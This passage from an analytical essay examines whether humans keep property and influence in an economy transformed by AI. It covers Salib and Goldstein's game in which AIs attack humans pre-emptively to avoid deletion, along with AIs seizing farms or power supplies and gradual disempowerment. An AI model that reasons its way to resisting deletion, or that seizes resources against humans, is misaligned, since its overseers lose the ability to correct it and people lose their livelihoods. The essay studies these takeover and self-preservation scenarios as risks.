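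- **Strong defence.** A group that nobody can conquer can live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea.

New technology might make coordination easier. States could put large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty, or rivals could jointly build robots to enforce one. But the rivals would have to be sure that neither side had tampered with the robots' design. The winning entry in a 2015 programming contest was a program for inspecting nuclear warheads. Its code looked harmless but would count an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, which would let a country claim to have dismantled weapons it still had.

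Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Rich people may find less to fight over, since each extra dollar matters less to them. Moral disagreements may shrink as people learn more facts, or because reflection leads everyone to similar values. Assadi doesn't predict any of this, and he notes that extra wealth might not always matter less to people as they get richer. Competition itself could also make values converge, if everyone who wanted something other than growth had already lost, but by then little worth protecting would remain.

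Assadi uses the three conditions to put a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future. It can't be less likely than the failure of all three, so

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance of holding arrives at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure is 12.5 per cent. Anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility therefore has to be confident about at least one condition or fairly confident about all of them. (The calculation leaves out extinction and a takeover by AI.)

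The elected governments that Goldstein and Salib rely on can restrain competition within their borders, for example by passing a law that makes every fish farm run a filter. It is less certain that they can restrain competition between countries. A country that taxes its citizens to pay for moral public goods may grow more slowly than a neighbour that doesn't, and the table of the two owners applies to countries as well.

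### Competing first and spending later

The most hopeful reply is that people who care about the long run can postpone doing good. According to Assadi, the first such argument he knows of was made by Carl Shulman in 2012, and Paul Christiano developed it a year later. In Shulman's example, one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first can send out the same probes as the second, with an extra instruction to start creating happy lives once there are no more galaxies to reach. The instruction would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be about four days late after travelling ten billion light years at close to the speed of light.

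If the woman who spent a third of her returns had waited 500 years to spend anything and reinvested all her returns until then, she would have kept pace with her rival. She would then have had 148 times as much wealth as she did by spending all along.

Christiano (2019) later stated a general form of the idea for AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers the claim that whatever an AI with the wrong values might do to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose. If the claim holds, a group that starts with 99 per cent of the resources should expect to end up with about 99 per cent.

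But some people value things that must happen soon. A woman who wants to relieve hunger this year gains nothing by her own standards from a larger fortune in 500 years. Other values restrict how people compete. If one company runs miserable digital workers because they are cheaper, a company that refuses to do so can't do the same now and make up for it later. Carlsmith counts such moral constraints as a competitive disadvantage for good values that would remain even if engineers could make AIs pursue any given goal.

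Values may also change during the wait. Assadi warns that competition can alter what people want before they are free to choose. If each generation of an owner's heirs has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning her purpose, the purpose has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 generations. Digital minds could preserve their goals much better by comparing copies of them and correcting errors. But one comment on Christiano's earlier essay *Why might the future be good?* points out that people would have to build such minds before selection had gone much further, and succeed in giving them altruistic values.

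Carlsmith's hardest case is a value system whose only goals are to consume resources and expand, which he compares to locusts. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wants to use that galaxy can't copy them without destroying it. Shulman's answer was to burn resources early, when each gain in speed still brings many more galaxies within reach, and to stop as the empty galaxies run out. The expansion of the universe helps because it limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the race eventually ends.

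This works only if people can keep what they have saved. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked might reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. That is one person's guess, but it shows how much depends on whether weapons will favour defence, which nobody yet knows. Companies are in a worse position than whoever holds a galaxy, because a rival can take their customers at any time, so it may never be safe for them to stop competing.

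People also make mistakes that their rivals don't. Christiano concedes that some will hand their resources to an AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai objected that an AI that goes along with its owner's errors of judgement will do much worse than one that understands her true goals and plans well for them, especially if other AIs can exploit those errors. The reply succeeds only if enough people have aims that can be postponed, avoid such mistakes, keep their aims intact and hold secure property at the end.

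Even then, competition would only have preserved the shares that different values started with, as with the patient benefactors and statue-builders described earlier. And even if people with good values did gain more than their share of influence, they might fail to make the future go well, as *Should we expect the future to be good* argues in response to Christiano.

### What would count as evidence

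Experience so far suggests that competition leaves people room to act on their values. Companies give to charity and stay in business, and rich countries keep costly rules for centuries. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer and would give them more energy. He also gives two reasons this may not last. First, most people have room to act on their values because they now live far above subsistence, but population could one day grow enough to use up that surplus. Second, technology has changed so quickly that the most competitive practices have never had time to displace the rest. A practice that wins under one technology may lose under the next, so if progress slowed, the winning practices would have longer to spread.

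Slow human reproduction has helped too. Bostrom (2009) noted that the world economy had grown by about 3 per cent a year over three decades while population growth had fallen to just over 1 per cent. People in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and evolution would need many generations to change that. Digital workers could multiply as fast as someone could build computers for them.

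Past companies also depended on human workers. Christiano points out that a foundation can grow only by hiring staff, who gradually shift its values back towards those of the population they come from. This has made it hard for any organisation to pass on unusual values, whether good or bad. A company that could copy its workers exactly could keep its values for much longer. Values would then differ more consistently between companies, so competition could select among them more effectively.

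Even good data from today's markets would show the effect only faintly. Over 30 years, a gap of one percentage point in annual growth makes one fortune about 35 per cent larger than another that started equal. If yearly growth typically varies by 15 points around its average, a comparison of two companies over 30 years would be off by about 4 points either way, too much to detect a one-point gap. Comparing a hundred companies that spend heavily on their ideals with a hundred that don't would cut the error to about 0.4 points, if the companies' growth rates were independent. A persistent gap would count against the fifth premise, while finding no gap would support it, but only for an economy with human workers.

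Experiments with AI agents could come closer to the conditions that matter. Researchers could let agents with different aims earn money in a simulated market and pay for copies of themselves, then vary how exact the copies are and whether the agents can make binding agreements. If agents that wanted something besides growth kept their share as long as copying was exact, that would support Shulman and Christiano's reply. If they lost it even with exact copying, the researchers could check whether those agents had spent too early, broken their agreements or met rivals whose methods they were unwilling to adopt.

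## Whether human owners keep their place

The sixth premise is that human claims to property will stay enforceable and will keep directing what the economy produces. Someone who reinvests for centuries in order to do good later depends on this, because she must still own her fortune when the time comes. So does anyone who plans to live off savings once machines do most of the work. The premise would fail if AIs far more capable than people took human property. It could also fail if AIs respected human property rights but companies found better customers than humans.

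### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), who also defend long-term liberalism, ask in *AI Rights for Human Safety* whether the law could keep the peace between people and AIs. They consider AIs that can plan, are roughly as capable as people and have some goals that their owners don't share. The law treats such an AI as its owner's property, so she may delete or retrain it whenever she likes. She will often want to, because she pays for every hour it spends on its own goals. Deletion would end its chances of achieving those goals, so it has a reason to attack first. Since the police and the army would take her side, it also has a reason to disable everyone who might help her.

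Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the same problem the fish farmers had with their filters.

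Salib and Goldstein invented the figures. Only the order of the figures matters for this result, but that order is also an assumption. If a surprise attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the victim could do a lot of damage before losing, AIs that expected the other side to keep the peace would do better to keep it too.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A law against deleting AIs would not reliably help either. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, such a law gives obedient AIs a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit them 3,500, so the AIs prefer obedience to a war that would bring them only 1,000. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999, that is all there is to divide. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, leaving humans less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the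 AIs alone. AIs might not believe the promise anyway, since humans would give something up by keeping it and could withdraw it later.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small contracts. If an AI agreed to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and either side cheated, a court could order that side to pay damages. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

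That total makes peace look safer than it is. In the model, an attack at any stage cancels the attacker's earlier earnings, but a real attacker might keep them. It would then weigh what it would gain by attacking against only the gains from trades still to come.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if the discount rate is high enough, no number of trades is sufficient. If each trade counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth

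3 + 3(1 − *d*) + 3(1 − *d*)² + … = 3/*d*

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. If the two sides trade every day, they can discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, even Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent would be too high for them to prefer peace. *d* also has to include the risk that trade will stop for some other reason, such as people running out of things to sell.

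Even when peace is worth more than a surprise attack, attacking is the best reply to an attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that their game then becomes a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it trusts the other to do so. If peace is worth 5,001 to each side, a one in 1,000 chance that the other will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If peace is worth 10,000, cooperating is the better choice even when that chance is as high as 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, partly because this would show that humans intend to trade.

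They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these cases could not have replaced each other with cheap machines.

### What human labour would be worth

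The peace lasts only while people have something to sell. AIs might want to buy people's land and machines, but Salib and Goldstein point out that these sales would end once the AIs had what they wanted. After that, trade would depend on AIs having a use for human labour.

Salib and Goldstein think this could last a long time because of comparative advantage. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. In the same way, an AI might hire people to look after its servers if it had better uses for the computer chips it would need to do the job itself. The more valuable those other uses were, the more it would be willing to pay.

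Chips are a convenient example because people don't need them to live. If AIs are short of energy instead, human workers use up energy the AIs need. Salib and Goldstein concede that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, as the earlier example of the horses showed. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, pointed out that it doesn't guarantee safety from seizure either. If a robot needs 1 kilowatt-hour for a job that takes a farmer two hours, an AI that could use the robot instead will pay her at most 1 kilowatt-hour per job, or 4 for an eight-hour day. If she needs 10 a day for food, heat and shelter, she can't live on her wages even though both sides gain from the trade. And if solar panels on her farm would produce 50 a day, an AI would gain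 more than twelve times as much by seizing the farm as by hiring her.

In this example, the farmer's land is worth far more than her labour. If the law protects her title, she can rent the farm out for up to 50 kilowatt-hours a day and live comfortably without working. But in Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs keep the peace in the long run because they want human labour. Hers is worth too little to protect the farm, so AIs would need some other reason to respect her title.

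### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, offers such a reason. He argues that property is secure mainly because owners need one another to respect it. Alaska's wealth is about $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and the other 49 states could outvote and outfight the Alaskans. In his view, the main reason they don't take it is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. His example is the Bolsheviks, who seized industry and crops without payment between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years.

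AIs that owned property would face a similar risk. If some of them robbed humans, the rest would have to ask whether a stronger group might rob them next. This would give AIs a reason to respect human property even if people did no work and lived on rents and dividends. Assadi adds that giving AIs rights would reward companies for building AIs with good aims. An AI that could keep its wages would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to, so companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay it.

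Assadi describes several ways his argument could fail. A single AI that could overpower everyone would have no other AIs to worry about. Sudden self-improvement might produce such an AI, but he puts the chance of that self-improvement at only 5 to 10 per cent. AIs might coordinate so well that they could divide up human property without endangering their own. He doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can hide their strength or break their promises. AIs might also agree to respect only property owned by AIs.

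The last possibility is hard to dismiss, because owners can feel safe while others lose their property, as long as they trust that the robbery won't extend to them. Assadi thinks Andrew Jackson's decision to strip the Cherokees and other tribes of their land significantly harmed Americans, since it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. But white Americans went on buying land and building factories, apparently without fearing that they would be next. AIs might recognise the boundary between themselves and humans just as easily.

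Assadi replies that AIs will probably join the economy gradually and work in organisations alongside people, so AIs would have no obvious reason to unite against humans. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would give them such a reason, as slavery gave enslaved people a reason to revolt. His case is fairly persuasive if many different AIs spread slowly through existing companies, but much less so if one group of very capable AIs appears suddenly.

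Hanson relied on a similar fear of disorder in *Chalmers Reply #2*, another answer to the philosopher David Chalmers. He wanted courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts strictly, so that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. For example, a woman might leave a fund that pays its managers every year as long as they keep a forest standing. If courts enforced such contracts widely, he argued, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear that other contracts would break down too. He accepted that this might not work in every scenario, but thought it far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs, and any systems they created, would always have certain benign values.

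A contract of this kind can secure only what a court can check, such as whether the forest is still standing, and not whether its managers care about it. The contract could also become worthless without anyone breaking it. A reader of Hanson's essay pointed out that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth. The reader also imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal, and eventually making people pay for their own oxygen.

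### Can AIs have rights without growing too strong?

Rights that let an AI trade also let it accumulate wealth. It could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable, until it no longer needed to trade with people.

Salib and Goldstein answer that rights make a difference only for AIs of middling power. Weak AIs couldn't do much harm with them, and AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no losses would attack with or without them. Salib and Goldstein expect war with the AIs in between if those AIs have no rights, so in their model rights can at worst postpone it. They admit that a postponed war could be worse, since the AIs would have had time to grow stronger. They therefore want to attach duties to the rights. AIs could lose money or the right to trade if they bought weapons or improved their own abilities without human oversight. They would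 also have no general right to copy themselves or keep their activities private.

The claim that rights can only postpone a war depends on the original table, in which war is certain without rights. If owners could keep such AIs under control for decades, granting them rights might create a new danger. Humans would also have to stay strong enough to enforce the duties.

How much property people could keep also depends on their strength. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If AIs would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, they could expect about 98 per cent from fighting and would prefer peace only if it left humans with less than about 2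 per cent. People could keep more than that only if the AIs had some further reason not to fight, such as gains from trade or fear of one another.

### When property is safe but production turns elsewhere

People could keep all their shares and title deeds and still lose influence over what the economy does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

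Labour income is about 60 per cent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Companies pay people because they need workers, and people's spending then decides what companies make. If AIs do the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less to spend. AIs also take over more of the decisions inside companies, and AI-run companies increasingly buy from one another. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits, so they have less reason to care what their citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, because economic power can be used to shape politics and culture.

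Sales between AI-run companies don't by themselves show that people have lost influence. Suppose an AI-run farm sells wheat to an AI-run mill for $1, the mill sells flour to an AI-run bakery for $2, and the bakery sells a loaf to a man for $4. Companies spent $3 of the $7, but everything they bought went into his loaf. An AI agent that buys its user's groceries doesn't reduce her influence either, as long as it buys what she wants. People lose influence when AIs spend money on their own goals, or when companies reinvest their profits forever instead of paying their owners.

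Human influence therefore depends on people's share of final spending, which can fall while total output grows. Suppose people do all the final spending today, worth $100 trillion a year, and AI later makes the economy ten times as large.

| | Today | Later, without transfers | Later, if people receive half of AIs' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $100 trillion | $1,000 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
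| Spending by people | $100 trillion | $200 trillion | $600 trillion |
| Spending by AIs on their own ends | $0 | $800 trillion | $400 trillion |
| Human share | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Without transfers, people become twice as rich but control only a fifth of spending. If people and AIs each spend a tenth of their money on land, people get a fifth of it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their needs. The first could lead to the second, because people need land and energy to live, and AIs might outbid them for both.

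Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace would make this problem worse by giving AIs rights to wages and property, which would let them buy things for themselves. If AIs had to spend everything on their owners' behalf, human demand would still direct the market.

### Can redistribution keep people as customers?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib make four replies to Kulveit and colleagues. The first is redistribution. Voters don't want to starve, so if AI displaces most workers, they will demand transfers. A government can give ordinary people any share of the economy's wealth, and as that share grows, companies will produce more of what ordinary people want. In the table, transferring half of AIs' income to humans raises the human share of spending from 20 to 60 per cent.

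This works only if voters still control the government, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Today, people who can't persuade their government can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The model that Goldstein and Salib borrow from Acemoglu and Robinson depends on a continuing threat of revolt, which AIs loyal to the state could remove. Goldstein and Salib reply that those AIs might have their own goals and, if they were poor, might also want redistribution. But poor AIs might want the money for themselves, and if they got it, the human share of spending could fall further.

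Redistribution is easier to count on in the near future, while people still have jobs as well as votes. They could use that power to write transfers into constitutions or to acquire shares in AI companies. Those gains would be less certain to last after people lost the power to strike.

Heavy taxes would also give AIs less reason to keep the peace. If a tax takes half of what they gain from trade, each trade in the earlier model is worth 1.5 to them instead of 3, and they prefer peace only if *d* is below 0.03 per cent. Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax foreign companies heavily enough to make the companies' property rights worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trading with them. But for humans to keep control of 95 per cent of spending, the government in the example would have to take about 94 per cent of AIs' income.

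### Would an AI economy be like an oil state?

Goldstein and Salib's second reply concerns rentier states, which live off income from something like oil and so have little need of their citizens. They trace Kulveit and colleagues' point about taxes on AI profits to work on such states, including a 1987 analysis by the economist Hazem Beblawi. He was writing about rents from abroad, such as a Gulf state's income from oil exports, and said that even a substantial rent from inside a country is not enough to make it a rentier state. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state funded by taxes on AI would depend on the citizens who owned the AIs. If these owners refused to pay or shut down production, the state would lose revenue, just as it would in a strike today. They add that Norway has a great deal of oil and a government that still responds to its voters.

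Even if Beblawi's definition doesn't fit an AI economy, the danger he described may still exist. Foreign oil money matters because it lets a government pay its bills without relying on most of its people. According to Goldstein and Salib, a rentier state also needs only a small part of its population to collect the rent, and an automated economy could easily meet that condition.

A strike by owners is also weaker than a strike by workers. Striking miners withhold work that the state needs, whereas owners of AIs withhold only their permission. If AIs can run the data centres, a government with enough force can seize the centres and keep them running. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it still depends on its citizens' work. Its experience suggests that a democracy can survive a large income from natural resources, but doesn't show that one could survive needing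 nobody's labour.

### Who would own the AIs, and what could people earn?

In their third reply, Goldstein and Salib complain that Kulveit and colleagues say little about who would own the AIs. A government might own one dominant AI, a few companies might compete, many people might own cheap AIs, or billions of AIs might own themselves. Ownership depends partly on tax policy, because large transfers let more people own AIs, and a state that taxes AI then depends on more of its citizens. Goldstein and Salib think voters would keep their influence even if one private company owned all AI labour, because a majority could easily vote to take its wealth or regulate it.

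Wide ownership and responsive government could support each other in this way, but narrow ownership could also sustain itself, because a few owners with enough influence over the state could keep taxes low and their holdings large. The outcome may therefore depend on how widely people own AI companies when wages start to fall, which is a reason to spread shares early, as Bostrom's plan tries to do.

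The reply also weakens the hope that property will stay secure. If voters can easily take the company's wealth, other owners might reasonably fear they are next, as Assadi warns. But if the company's AIs can protect it from voters, the majority may not be able to take anything.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that wages must collapse. People may prefer a human nurse or musician, and may pay more for one as they get richer. If machines make most things cheap while some tasks still need people, those tasks can take up a growing share of spending, which economists call a Baumol effect. Comparative advantage could also keep wages high, because an employer would pay a person up to the value of the other work this frees an AI to do. But Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could fall if AIs ran out of valuable work or needed the same scarce inputs as people. AIs might also stop hiring people if explaining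 a job to them cost too much.

High wages could prevent hardship without preserving influence. Suppose people earn $60 trillion in wages in a $100 trillion economy. If their pay triples while the economy grows tenfold, wages fall from 60 to 18 per cent of the total. Wages would keep their share only if spending on human work grew as fast as the rest of the economy. A Baumol effect might bring that about as long as people did most of the spending, but this is less likely if the main spenders are AIs that mainly buy chips and energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain tasks, though they call this speculative.

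### Would people let it happen?

Goldstein and Salib think Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to how institutions would respond. Jedlička makes a related criticism from sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that the society they imagine slides towards disaster with no serious opposition.

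Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect AI to take away their power might likewise organise against it before it does. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI. Such a break could happen even if the technology never arrived.

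This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A major conflict over AI could end with protections for ordinary people, or with a few people in control of everything. Resistance would also work best while companies still needed workers, when many people might not feel they had lost anything. In the example of the growing economy, people's spending doubles while their share of the total falls to a fifth, so anyone who looked only at living standards would see no reason to object.
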